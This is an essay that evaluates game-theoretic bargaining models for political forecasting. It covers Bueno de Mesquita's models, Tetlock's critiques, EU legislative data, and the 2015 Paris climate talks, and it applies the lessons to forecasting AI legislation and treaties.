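Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who ran role-play experiments, objected in 2002 that the experts had done as well as the model. Feder's 1995 article had indeed reported accuracy of about 90 percent for both. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the bull's-eye results, and that in the cases Feder examined, the model was right whenever it disagreed with the experts.

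That is a good answer to Green's objection, but it would be stronger if Bueno de Mesquita had said in how many cases the model and the experts disagreed. The result could easily be luck if there were five such cases, but not if there were fifty.

Philip Tetlock raised different objections in *Reading tarot on K Street*, his 2009 review of Bueno de Mesquita's book *The Predictioneer's Game*. He classed the book as an attempt to derive forecasts from a single theory, and recalled that most forecasters in his own competitions could not beat a rule that always predicted "more of the same". He praised Bueno de Mesquita for keeping score, which few social scientists do. But he pointed out that a 90 percent hit rate is no achievement for a meteorologist who predicts no rain in Phoenix. A forecaster who always predicts war will also predict every war correctly, but will raise constant false alarms.

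In reply, Bueno de Mesquita listed 18 of the questions the model had tackled, including whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed, who would win Nicaragua's 1990 election, and whether the Italian government would fall over wage indexing. These were not easy questions, but the CIA has kept the dates of the forecasts classified, so outsiders can't work out how often a forecast of "nothing changes" would have been right. Some questions also look hard to score, such as what stand the Mexican government would take on official corruption. He also pointed to hundreds of forecasts that he and others had published in journals before the outcomes were known. Those are better evidence for outsiders, who can check each one.

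Tetlock's most serious objection was that the model might be no more accurate than the average of its experts' forecasts. An average is often more accurate than most of the forecasts in it, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If three experts forecast 20, 40 and 75 and the outcome is 50, they miss by 30, 10 and 25 points, but their average of 45 misses by only 5. A model could therefore beat all three experts and still be less accurate than their average.

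In the 2011 Cato Unbound debate, Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner asked for a contest run by a neutral body with published data and scoring rules, and for a breakdown of the method that would show which step adds accuracy. Bueno de Mesquita said he was eager to take part in the forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies were about to run, and that he had already given Tetlock dozens of forecasts by his own students. He did not see what a breakdown would achieve, because the parts of a game-theory model work together.

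For each question, the modeller could compare the average of the experts' own predictions, the weighted median before any bargaining, and the model's final forecast with the outcome. This would show whether the model's challenges and concessions improve on the starting data. The CIA results, as Bueno de Mesquita summarises them, include no figure for the experts' average, so they do not resolve Tetlock's objection.

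Bueno de Mesquita did cite one head-to-head contest. In 2003 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, tested about six quantitative methods on the same questions about al Qaeda's tactics and targets over two years. He reported that his method won and cost the least. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the contest was not open, since all the entrants were probably similar theory-driven models, and that a simple average or a team of good generalists might have beaten them all.

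### Rebuilding the model from the published papers

Bueno de Mesquita has not published the model's code, because his former firm owns it, but he has said that his papers contain enough of the mathematics for others to build something close to it. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, tried this in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), piecing the model together from his books and papers from 1980 to 2009.

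The team found that no single paper describes the whole procedure. Some symbols are undefined, and one formula for utility contradicts the more detailed explanations elsewhere. The 1997 version of the risk calculation swaps two subscripts, which reverses its meaning. No paper fully explains how to sort pairs of parties into conflict, compromise and stalemate, so the team had to work out part of the method themselves. They noted that Bueno de Mesquita had not described in the open literature how he collects data from experts. Much of the accuracy could come from good interviewing, which another modeller would have to learn separately.

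They tested their version on a published example from 1994, in which ten European countries negotiated over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted 4 years, Belgium, Ireland and Greece wanted 7, and France, Italy and the UK wanted 10. Bueno de Mesquita's model gave 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the countries were willing to negotiate a little longer. The actual result was 8.83.

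The model's forecasts were more accurate than simple averages of the same data. The weighted mean of the starting positions is 7.4 years and the weighted median is 7, and both are off by well over a year. The model's two forecasts are off by about six months and three months.

The rebuilt model gave 8.4 years after one round, close to the original. It then gave 9.9 for four rounds, dropped to 7.4, and rose to 9.6 by the eighth. Scholz and colleagues found no reason in the algorithm why the results should settle. If they don't, the forecast depends on when the modeller stops, and in this case stopping at the wrong round would have made it more than a year less accurate.

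For Belgium and France, the rebuilt model did match the original on a coarser result, namely which of the other countries expected to gain or lose from a challenge. The published graph for the Netherlands did not match the team's results for that country, but it did match their results for Luxembourg, so they concluded that the graph was mislabelled.

They also found that the results depend heavily on the probability Q. They got their match by assuming that Q was 1, meaning that other parties never move unless challenged. With Q at 0.5, Belgium and Greece each had a different kind of relationship with the Netherlands. The papers use both values. For a second published example, from 1997, their results were very different from the original with either value.

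Scholz and colleagues concluded that it was too early to build the model into software agents. Their failures don't prove that the original model is wrong, since they may have misread a step that the papers describe badly. Anyone can test its forecasts without seeing the code, and Bueno de Mesquita has offered versions of his models free online to students and academics. But a government that used such a model on AI policy would have to defend the model's advice to critics, and it could not do that well without knowing how the model turns inputs into forecasts. A modeller can at least run the calculation with both values of Q and report whether the answer changes.

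### Forecasting democracy from 1980 data

In his 2010 reply to Tetlock, Bueno de Mesquita also tested a model against the rule "nothing changes". He used his later model, which adds a fourth input for how willing each party is to compromise, to forecast the level of democracy in about 100 countries for every year from 1981 to 2008. He took the outcomes from Polity, a dataset that scores each country every year from autocracy to democracy, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100.

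All the inputs described the world in 1980. A country's position was its democracy score, and its influence was the size of its economy. Its salience was based on an estimate of its leader's risk of losing power. Each round of bargaining represented one year. Bueno de Mesquita called the data crude because they covered pressure between countries but not domestic politics.

He had to beat the forecast that each country would keep its 1980 score. The table gives the errors in points on the 0–100 scale.

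| Years | Mean error, model | Mean error, no change | Median error, model | Median error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 | 15 | 10 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 | 12 | 15 |

In the 1980s, "no change" had half the model's mean error. The model predicted change too early, before the end of the Cold War set off a wave of democratisation. After 1990 the model had the smaller mean error, by a growing margin. But "no change" still had the smaller median error in the 1990s, and very large errors affect the median less than the mean. Over all 28 years, the mean error was about 18 points for the model and 20 for "no change", weighting the three periods by their number of observations.

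The model looks better at predicting whether a country's type of government would change. Of 98 countries, 72 changed. The model misclassified 8, with 6 false alarms and 2 missed changes, while predicting change everywhere would have been wrong 26 times. This is a fair answer to Tetlock's worry about false alarms, at least for this later model. The model was less successful at predicting how far governments would change. Of the 1,282 yearly scores in the most democratic group, it put 604 in the middle group.

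The test was retrospective, even though its data stopped at 1980. Bueno de Mesquita knew about the democratic wave when he designed it, and he set the new fourth input using a theory published in 2009. He may not have adjusted anything to fit the outcome, but readers can't rule out that knowing it influenced his choices. The test also had no baseline that allowed for a trend. A rule such as "countries in the middle of the scale drift towards democracy" might have done as well with far less work.

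The early error matters for anyone forecasting whether a bill will pass by a deadline, because a bargaining model can be right about where the parties will end up but wrong by years about when. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that his models are still imperfect at predicting timing, so he asks the experts how long each round of bargaining would take. In a forecast of whether Congress will pass a law on frontier AI by the end of 2027, the experts' judgment of that time could matter more than anything else in the calculation. The bargaining model is more useful for estimating how strict a law would be if it passed.

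## European Union laws: bargaining models against a weighted average

European Union laws are a better test of how well bargaining models forecast a law's content, because the data are public and several teams have worked on the same disputes. Much of this work began with *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. Its contributors applied a range of models to one set of past EU decisions and compared the forecasts with the final laws. They also tested a simple baseline, the average of the parties' positions, and none of the complex models clearly beat it.

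### The 162 disputed issues

The data cover 162 disputed issues from 66 proposals by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which drafts its laws. Ministers from the EU's member states, of which there were then fifteen, voted on each proposal in the Council. Approval required either unanimity or a qualified majority, in which larger states had more votes. The elected European Parliament also had to agree under the codecision procedure, but under consultation it only gave an opinion, which the Council could ignore. For each issue, the data give the position and salience of the governments, the Commission and the Parliament, and the position of the final law.

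*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process* (Arregui Moreno, 2006) describes how the researchers collected these numbers. They chose controversial proposals from 1999 and 2000 and interviewed experts who knew the negotiations. The experts named the questions in dispute, arranged the possible answers to each on an issue scale, and marked each party's position just after the Commission published its proposal. A salience of 50 meant that a party would argue its case but not use its power to get its way.

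One proposal concerned subsidies for renewing fishing fleets. The first issue was how many tonnes of old ships had to be scrapped for every 100 tonnes of new ones. The expert scored the existing rule of 100 tonnes as 0 and the British demand for 150 to 180 tonnes as 100. The Commission wanted 130 tonnes, which the expert scored as 90. A scale proportional to tonnage would have put it between 38 and 60, so the scores rely a good deal on the expert's judgment. Ten governments wanted no change, and the final law kept the existing rule.

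The parties' influence was harder to measure. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reports that when researchers asked fifteen experts to rate each government's power from 0 to 100, the ratings ranged from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg and from 0 to 80 for Austria. Most tests therefore use a formula based on voting rules, the Shapley-Shubik index. It counts how often each party's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one, across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose three parties have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and 51 votes win. The first party is decisive in four of the six possible orders and the others in one each, so the index gives the party with 49 votes the same power as the party with 1.

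### Voting rules or bargaining

Procedural models derive the outcome from the voting rules. Suppose the current policy is at 0, the Commission wants 80, and a law needs the consent of a government that wants 30. That government prefers anything between 0 and 60 to the current policy, since 60 is as far from 30 as 0 is. If the Commission can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it proposes 60 and the government accepts. If the government wants 0, no change can pass. This reasoning correctly predicts the outcome on the fisheries issue, because the governments that wanted no change had more than enough votes to block one.

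Bargaining models focus on the talks before the vote. The voting rules still matter, because they affect each party's influence, but the outcome comes from negotiation. The simplest of these models is the weighted mean, which EU researchers call the compromise model:

forecast = Σ(pᵢ × sᵢ × xᵢ) / Σ(pᵢ × sᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the position of party i, pᵢ its influence and sᵢ the issue's salience to it, and Σ sums over all parties. This formula gave the illustrative forecast of 39 for a law on frontier AI.

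Achen, a political scientist then at Princeton, gave the weighted mean a basis in game theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargaining between parties who can make binding agreements. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with each gain measured against having no deal.

Suppose that a failure to agree would cost every party the same large amount, D, and that each party's loss from a deal grows with the square of its distance from the party's position. Party i's gain from a deal at x is then D − sᵢ(x − xᵢ)². If more influential parties count for more, the Nash solution maximises this sum:

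Σ pᵢ × log(D − sᵢ(x − xᵢ)²)

When D is much larger than the losses, the logarithm is close to log D − sᵢ(x − xᵢ)²/D. The sum is then largest when Σ pᵢsᵢ(x − xᵢ)² is smallest, which happens at the weighted mean.

For example, suppose two parties with equal influence want outcomes of 20 and 80, with saliences of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted mean is 35. The first party would lose 0.75 × 60², or 2,700, by giving in completely. If each party would lose slightly more than that, 3,000, from a failure to agree, the Nash solution is about 36.

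The approximation is poor when a party can tolerate having no deal. If failure leaves the policy at 0, the first party, which wants 20, loses little by walking away, and the Nash solution drops to about 26. A forecaster working on the FRONTIER Act should therefore ask how much each party would lose if Congress passed nothing. The White House could probably tolerate that outcome much more easily than the bill's sponsors, so a weighted mean may predict too strict a law.

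### What the comparison found

The book's chapter *Evaluating political decision-making models*, by Achen, compared the models' forecasts. According to Golub, the weighted mean predicted better than any other model, but it typically missed by 17 to 27 points, depending on the legislative procedure. A plain average of the positions, not weighted by influence or salience, was just as accurate.

Arregui Moreno reports the errors of three bargaining models in more detail. They include Bueno de Mesquita's old expected-utility model, which EU researchers call the challenge model, and the Exchange Model, in which pairs of parties trade concessions across issues. He tested the weighted mean and the old model on 154 issues. He tested the Exchange Model on only 137 because it requires proposals with at least two issues. The table gives mean absolute errors in points.

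| Type of issue | Weighted mean | Exchange Model | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 23.5 | 25.2 | 28.8 |
| Either/or questions | 38.1 | 28.9 | 39.6 |
| Ranked options | 21.0 | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| Numerical scales | 17.6 | 24.6 | 24.5 |

The weighted mean's lead over the old model is statistically significant, but the differences between the other pairs are not. The weighted mean does worst on either/or questions, where the law must end up at 0 or 100 and an average nearly always falls in between. For a question like whether federal law will override state law, a forecaster should probably convert the average into a probability.

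An error of 23 points is large for practical use. If outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average, though it would probably have done worse here because many real outcomes are at the ends of the scale. On the illustrative scale for frontier AI, a forecast of 39 with an error of 23 points in either direction could mean anything from little more than voluntary promises to outside audits.

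Better measures of influence would remove only part of this error. Golub used a computer search that mimics evolution to find the influence scores that best fitted the 162 known outcomes. It started with 100 random sets of scores for the seventeen parties, then repeatedly kept and recombined the sets with the lowest errors. Over all issues, the average error fell from about 23 points to about 17. When each score had to stay within the range experts had given, the error fell only to about 20.

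Even these gains are larger than we should expect on new cases, because the search fitted seventeen scores to small groups of issues whose outcomes were already known. For the 56 issues under codecision with qualified majority voting, the best-fitting scores gave Germany, France, Italy and the UK no influence and Sweden the most, which may reflect chance more than the countries' actual power.

### Why the simple average did so well

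On the fisheries issue, the weighted median of the initial positions was 0, which was also the outcome. The old model started there, but its bargaining rounds moved the forecast to 64. The model treats parties far from the median as willing to take risks, so in the simulation the Commission, Britain, Denmark and Austria pressed their demands, and within a few rounds every other party had abandoned the existing rule. The weighted mean was closer, at 36.

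In *Evidence with insight*, the book's closing chapter, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) argue that such battles are rare in everyday EU lawmaking. Governments try to reach unanimous agreement even when a majority could legally decide. Their alliances also change from issue to issue, so they may later need the support of a government they could outvote now. Everyone therefore gets some concessions, and the result is close to the average. Models built on threats do badly, as do models that assume the Commission will exploit the voting rules. In the book's tests, models that relied only on procedure did worst, and the old model did only slightly better.

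In a 1994 book, by contrast, the old model was the most accurate on sixteen issues, but its lead was not statistically significant. Schneider and colleagues think the old model was lucky in that smaller sample.

They also point out that their data include only proposals that became law, and leave out any that the Commission withdrew or that remained undecided. The average may look better than it should, because disputes in which nobody would compromise are missing. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether a bill will pass.

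### The Predictioneer's Game

In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita published a test of his later model on the same data. This model, which he had used to forecast democracy, is known as the Predictioneer's Game, after his 2009 book. It replaces the old model's single decision, whether to challenge, with a longer game between each pair of parties.

The model's fourth input is called resolve. Despite the name, a high score means that a party is flexible. A party at 0 will accept no compromise, and a party at 100 cares so much about reaching a deal that it can accept any outcome. A party that wants strict AI rules but needs a law before an election might score 70, and a party that would rather have no law than a weak law might score 10.

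In each round, every party plays the game with every other party, once moving first and once moving second. With seventeen parties, there are 272 games. The first party can make a proposal or leave things as they are. The second can accept, make a counter-offer or try to coerce the first. A party facing coercion can back down or resist, and resisting leads to a clash in which both suffer losses. A game can end with the status quo, a compromise, one party giving in, or a clash.

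No party knows whether a rival is a hawk or a dove, or whether it is retaliatory or pacific. A hawk would rather force a rival to give in, even if it suffers losses itself, while a dove prefers to compromise. A retaliatory party fights back when threatened, while a pacific one gives in to avoid further losses. Each party starts with a probability of 0.5 for each trait and updates it by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For example, if hawks would make a threat in a given situation 80 percent of the time and doves 20 percent, one threat raises the probability that the rival is a hawk from 0.5 to 0.8.

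Each party uses these beliefs to look for an offer that leaves its rival no better off fighting than compromising. The model then discards proposals that aren't credible. A proposal is credible if the other party would give in to coercion, or if it requires a move smaller than that party's resolve score. For example, if the Senate negotiators are at 80 with a resolve score of 30, a proposal at 60 is credible because it requires them to move only 20 points. A proposal at 40 requires a move of 40 points, so it is credible only if they would give in to coercion.

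At the end of each round, each party moves to the weighted mean of the credible proposals it has received. The forecast for the round is the weighted mean of all credible proposals, smoothed by averaging it with the means for the rounds before and after. Influence, salience and resolve can change between rounds. The game stops when the parties' combined welfare is expected to fall in the next round. The Predictioneer's Game therefore also uses a weighted mean, but it averages the parties' offers, while the simple method averages their opening positions.

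Some steps use what Bueno de Mesquita calls "arbitrary heuristic rules", including those for estimating the costs of coercion and resistance. The article doesn't give these rules in full, so an outsider trying to rebuild this model would face some of the same problems as the Australian team that tried to rebuild the old one.

### The 2011 test

The 162 original issues had no expert estimates of resolve, so Bueno de Mesquita gave every party a resolve of 50. Thomson gave him nine additional EU issues that had these estimates. To see how much the estimates mattered, Bueno de Mesquita ran the nine issues both with them and with resolve set to 50. The table gives mean absolute errors for the version of the test in which all parties had equal influence, so only salience weighted the averages.

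| Issues | Predictioneer's Game | Old model | Weighted median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, with resolve known | 8.9 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 11.8 |
| The same 9, with resolve set to 50 | 22.2 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 11.8 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| 111 on new laws, not amendments | 23.4 | 31.1 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 22.5 |

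With full data, the new model had less than half the error of the old one and beat the weighted mean by 2.9 points. But the comparison covered only nine issues, and if the new model had missed one of them by another 26 points, its lead over the weighted mean would have disappeared.

The new model's accuracy depends heavily on the fourth input, resolve. Without real estimates of it (second row), the model did no better than the old one and much worse than the weighted mean. A forecaster who can't get good estimates of resolve from experts would do better to use the weighted mean. Resolve is probably also harder to estimate than position, because a party that wants concessions has a reason to look inflexible.

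The new model and the weighted mean were almost equally accurate on the 162 issues, and they gave identical forecasts on 63 of them. When Bueno de Mesquita used the voting-power index instead of equal influence, the weighted mean was more accurate, with an error of 23.7 against the new model's 25.8. With equal influence, the new model had a smaller median error (12.7 against 14.4), so it was closer on a typical issue but made some larger mistakes.

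Bueno de Mesquita argues that his models suit disputes with threats better than the EU's usual cooperation, so he looked separately at issues on which he expected more conflict. The new model beat the weighted mean by 2.5 points on the 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on, and by 0.4 points on the 111 issues about new laws. The two groups share 29 issues, so these are not independent tests. But the pattern fits his argument, and a first American law on frontier AI would be more like these issues than like an amendment to an old EU rule.

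The outcomes of all these issues were known long before the test. Bueno de Mesquita kept the model's rules fixed during the test, but he mentions earlier experiments in which removing the parties' uncertainty about each other made forecasts less accurate. These experiments suggest that he chose at least one feature of the model partly by looking at past outcomes, though he doesn't say which data he used. Hindsight may also have influenced the experts' estimates of resolve, if they made them after the negotiations.

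Missing data may also be a problem. Some governments had no recorded position on some issues, and Golub suspects that Bueno de Mesquita filled these gaps with estimates, which would make the results hard to interpret. The same objection applies to Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010). *Bargaining Power in the European Union* found that the best of the models it tested was a version of the Nash solution that takes salience into account. Its mean error on the 162 issues was 19.5, three points lower than that of either the Predictioneer's Game or the weighted mean.

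### Can the data rank the models?

Three points is a small difference when the positions themselves are uncertain. Junge and Koenig (2007) had already warned that scholars should specify the parties' preferences more carefully. Jonathan Slapin went further in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* (2014), arguing that errors in the data could make the wrong model perform best.

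His argument rests on averaging cancelling errors. Suppose an expert places a government at 36 when its true position is 30. In the procedural example above, this moves the predicted law from 60 to 72, doubling the error. In an average of fifteen equally weighted governments, the same error moves the forecast by only 0.4 points.

Slapin tested this by simulating 150 issues on which two parties bargained exactly as a simple procedural model predicts, with one making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He then added random errors to the positions and outcomes and checked whether the procedural model or the Nash solution better explained the results. He ran the simulation 1,000 times for each size of error.

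When the measurement error had a standard deviation of 2 points, meaning that most measurements were within 2 points of the truth, the procedural model always won, as it should have. At 4 points it won in 77 percent of runs, and at 8 points in less than 2 percent. Slapin considers 8 points about the least error one could expect in the EU data. That seems reasonable, given how freely the fisheries expert placed the Commission at 90.

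The same problem can distort estimates of who has power. In another simulation, Slapin gave the Council and the Parliament equal influence, but the analysis rated the Council as stronger in 92 percent of runs. The Council's position in the data is the average of several governments' positions, while the Parliament's is a single number, so the Council's is more accurate. When he corrected for this in real EU data, the estimated influence of the Commission and the Parliament roughly doubled.

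Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) reply in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*. They accept that measurement error matters but say that Slapin's result depends on an unrealistic spread of preferences. Slapin had drawn the Council's position at random between 0 and 60 and the other party's between 40 and 100, and always put the current policy at 0. In simulated data that more closely resembled the real pattern of positions, the procedural model made the most accurate forecasts when it was the true model, even with large errors. They conclude that measurement error probably didn't produce the earlier results, though they still see a use for procedural models.

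The reply makes it more likely that averages predict EU laws better than purely procedural models. It is weaker evidence for choosing between bargaining models that are a few points apart, because the simulations compared bargaining models with procedural ones. The 0.3-point gap between the Predictioneer's Game and the weighted mean is far too small to rank them.

### Tests on newer data

Researchers have since extended the data several times. The second version covers 331 issues from 125 proposals, including some from after the EU's enlargement in 2004. Thomson used it in a 2011 book to test more bargaining models but did not compare them with the weighted mean. Golub made that comparison for the period before enlargement and found that Thomson's most accurate model, a Nash solution that ignores the current policy, did no better than the mean. The third version, which Arregui and Perarnaud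 describe in *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (2022), added 16 legislative files.

Fabio Franchino and Camilla Mariotto tested the models on a separate set of laws, the rules on national budgets and debt that the EU adopted between 1997 and 2013. They coded 35 disputed issues and again found, in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* (2021), that the weighted mean was accurate and robust. They reported the same result in *Compromises, Procedures, and the Costs of Failure* (2025).

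Franchino and Mariotto also found a procedural model that did well. Procedural models usually assume that a government can keep the current policy without much harm if talks fail. In these negotiations, failure would have been very harmful, since it could have kept some countries out of the euro or delayed bailouts during the debt crisis. When they accounted for this harm, the model's forecasts improved but were still more sensitive to measurement errors than the weighted mean's. Earlier procedural models may therefore have done badly partly because researchers underestimated the harm of failure.

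All of these tests are retrospective. The newest data, from Bicchi and Arregui, cover the parliamentary term in which the EU adopted its AI Act and include the positions of the Council, the Commission and the Parliament's party groups. Earlier versions mostly treated the Parliament as a single actor, so researchers could use the new data to test whether an average of the groups' positions predicts laws better than one position for the whole Parliament.

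## The 2015 Paris climate talks: two models and a panel of experts

In 2015, six researchers published forecasts of the UN climate talks in Paris before the talks began, which rules out the hindsight that weakens the tests on EU laws. The Paris talks are the closest published analogue to negotiations over an AI treaty. Nearly 200 countries took part, and all of them had to consent to an agreement. They disagreed about how binding their commitments should be, who would check them and who would pay.

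Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues forecast the outcome of the talks with three methods: a survey of experts, Bueno de Mesquita's Predictioneer's Game, and the Exchange Model, which the sociologist Frans Stokman helped to develop. After the talks, they scored all three in *Predicting Paris* (2016).

### The same questions for models and experts

The team picked 13 disputed issues from the draft negotiating text and interviews with negotiators, and gave each a scale from 0 to 100. One issue was how much money countries should raise each year to help poorer ones deal with climate change. On its scale, 0 meant keeping the existing target of $100 billion, 20 an unspecified increase, 60 a target of $300 billion, and 100 at least $500 billion.

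The models had 16 parties: seven individual countries, the EU, and eight blocs such as the Alliance of Small Island States. The researchers worked out the parties' positions from 185 documents, supplemented with interviews. They judged each party's salience and flexibility partly by how often and how strongly it had argued a point. The models leave out companies and campaigners, and treat each bloc as having a single view. In *Predicting Paris*, Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita (2015) called their part of the work a feasibility study because the Predictioneer's Game normally models individual actors.

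For the survey, which needed none of these inputs, the team asked 104 people who followed the talks closely what outcome they expected on each scale. This was in September 2015, and 38 answered. A third of them were researchers and a quarter were negotiators. More than 80 percent came from a UN group made up mostly of Western countries, though the few others gave similar answers.

The team published all the forecasts in October and November, before the talks opened on 30 November. The forecasts they scored in 2016 differ slightly, because they reran the models on more comparable inputs. The Exchange Model had first used influence scores from negotiators, and the rerun used the researchers' own. This made little difference to its accuracy. Scored against the same outcomes, its two versions had mean errors of 23.8 and 18.5 points in the original forecasts, and 24.4 and 18.6 after the rerun.

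The Predictioneer's Game originally covered only 11 issues. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita left out the global emissions goals for 2050 and 2100 because too many parties had no clear position on them. The 2016 article added forecasts for both goals, so those two were not made in advance.

### How the Exchange Model works

The Predictioneer's Game handles each issue separately. In the Exchange Model, each party gives way on an issue it cares less about in return for a concession on one it cares about more.

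The model first calculates the weighted mean of the parties' positions on each issue, which it treats as the result everyone expects if nobody trades. It then looks for pairs of parties who could both gain from a trade. Two parties can trade if they are on opposite sides of the expected result on two issues and differ in which of the two matters more to them.

*Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations* (Stokman and Thomson, 2015) gives the example of the EU and India. The EU wanted strict monitoring of emission cuts, and in the model it offers India a concession on the advance review of countries' future pledges. The numbers below are illustrative, with salience in brackets. All three parties have equal influence.

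| Party | Position on monitoring | Position on advance review |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 100 (0.8) | 100 (0.4) |
| India | 0 (0.4) | 0 (0.8) |
| Island states | 50 (0.8) | 100 (0.8) |

The expected result is 60 on both issues. Suppose India moves from 0 to 50 on monitoring, and in return the EU moves from 100 to 50 on advance review. The expected result rises to 70 on monitoring and falls to 50 on advance review.

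The EU gets a result 10 points closer to its position on monitoring, which is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8 to it. It loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 on advance review, so its net gain is 4. India gains on advance review and loses on monitoring, and its net gain is also 4. The model always sets the terms of a trade so that both sides gain equally.

The island states took no part in the trade, but it moves both results away from what they want. They lose 8 on each issue, or 16 in total. A party that wanted strict monitoring and no advance review would have gained without conceding anything. The model adds up these side effects for every party, because a country that loses heavily from other countries' deals may refuse to sign the treaty.

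The model carries out the most valuable trades first. A trade happens only if neither party has a better one, and afterwards neither may make another trade that harms its partner. Each party then starts the next round between its old position and its new one, staying closer to the old one if it cares a lot about the issue. The positions have usually stopped moving after ten rounds, and the forecast is the weighted mean of the final positions.

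Stokman and Thomson's model of the Paris talks produced 129 possible trades in the first round and 1,330 over all ten rounds. China, Brazil and a small bloc that included Switzerland and South Korea lost the most overall. Stokman and Thomson advised negotiators to give China and Brazil good reasons to accept the deal, through special provisions if necessary.

They ran the model in two versions. In the inclusive version, parties could trade any issue for any other. In the restricted version, they could trade only within three groups of issues: money, long-term emissions goals, and everything else. The team had evidence that negotiators dealt with the financial issues fairly separately from the others.

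### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives mean absolute errors in points. The second column leaves out the 2050 and 2100 goals. Sprinz and colleagues did not report a "guess the middle" baseline, but their published outcomes are enough to calculate one.

| Method | All 13 issues | 11 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' forecasts | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Exchange Model, restricted | 18.6 | 17.1 |
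| Always guessing 50 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| Individual experts, on average | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Exchange Model, inclusive | 24.4 | 22.5 |

Neither model clearly beat a baseline forecast of 50 on all 13 issues, while the experts' average beat it by about 4 points. The restricted Exchange Model was 0.2 points better than the baseline on all the issues and worse on the 11. The Predictioneer's Game probably did worse on the 11 issues than reported, since the forecasts printed in the article give an error of 19.3 points instead of 18.0.

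By hit rate, too, the Predictioneer's Game did no better in Paris than always guessing 50. Both came within 10 points on 4 of the 13 issues and within 20 points on 8. The 2016 article repeats the claim that Bueno de Mesquita's models are right more than 90 percent of the time. Even if a miss of 30 points counts as a success, the game was right on 11 issues, or 85 percent, and the constant guess was right on 12.

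The Exchange Model calculates the weighted mean of the opening positions before any trading, but the article does not give the mean's error, so readers can't tell whether ten rounds of simulated trading improved on it in Paris. On EU laws, the weighted mean had done at least as well as the Exchange Model.

### What was statistically significant

Sprinz and colleagues compared the methods in pairs with a sign test, which counts the issues on which each method was closer to the outcome. The only significant difference was that the experts' average beat the individual experts on all 13 issues.

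That result was almost guaranteed, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, as the earlier example of three experts showed. When errors are all in the same direction, nothing cancels. If two experts guess 50 and 70 for an outcome of 40, they miss by 20 on average, and their average guess of 60 also misses by 20. The error of the average guess can therefore never be larger than the experts' average error. The size of the gain is more informative. Averaging cut the error by about 6 points, more than the gap between any of the models and the baseline.

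The other differences could be due to chance. With 13 issues, a method has to be closer to the outcome on at least 11 to pass the usual test of significance. The experts' average was closer than the restricted Exchange Model on 8 issues, than the Predictioneer's Game on 9 and than the inclusive Exchange Model on 10. The difference between the two versions of the Exchange Model was nearly significant (p = .07). The Predictioneer's Game and the restricted Exchange Model were each closer on six issues and drew on one. The issues also affected each other, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent issues would.

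So the study gives no reason to prefer the models to the experts, though it does not prove that the experts were better. The survey also took far less work, since it needed only one questionnaire. A team forecasting an AI treaty could run a similar survey in two weeks.

The models might still improve on a survey of experts if their errors differ from the experts'. Before the talks, the two models' forecasts correlated at 0.65 with each other but hardly at all with the experts', according to the team's joint presentation (Bueno de Mesquita, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2015, also called *Predicting Paris*). Averaging the experts' forecast with the restricted Exchange Model's gives an error of 14.0, slightly below the experts' 14.9. But without the 2050 and 2100 goals, the gain disappears and both have an error of 11.6.

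### Where the models and the experts went wrong

The models made some of their worst errors on money. The Exchange Model's published forecast was 77, or about $375 billion a year, and the Predictioneer's Game gave 55. The countries agreed only on an unspecified increase, which the team scored as 20. Before the talks, *Predicting Paris* (Kallbekken and Sælen, 2015) had reported that 95 percent of the surveyed experts expected either an unspecified increase or no new target.

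Both models average what the parties want, and many poorer countries wanted large sums and cared a lot about the issue. But the rich countries would have to pay, and no majority could make them. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita noted that every industrialised country wanted less than the forecast amount and that some might use a veto, but their forecast didn't reflect this. An AI treaty could raise the same problem if countries without advanced AI asked for computing power or funding from those that have it. A modeller should check whether the party that has to deliver can refuse.

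The experts forecast the emissions goal for 2100 much less accurately than the models did. More than a third of them expected no goal, and the panel's average forecast was 33, while the models forecast 85 to 91. The team scored the outcome as 80, which stood for a goal of zero net emissions. The experts may have underestimated how willing governments are to make promises that fall due long after they leave office.

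On six of the 13 issues, the experts' most common answer exactly matched the scored outcome. Two thirds of them, for example, expected a binding agreement with non-binding national targets that countries had to report on. When the possible outcomes are separate options, the most common answer can be more useful than an average that falls between two of them.

The experts could also consider things the models left out. Håkon Sælen, one of the researchers, told Climate Home News that the models can't capture how the mood at a conference can shift in response to events. The United States and China had both become much keener on a deal than they were before the previous big summit.

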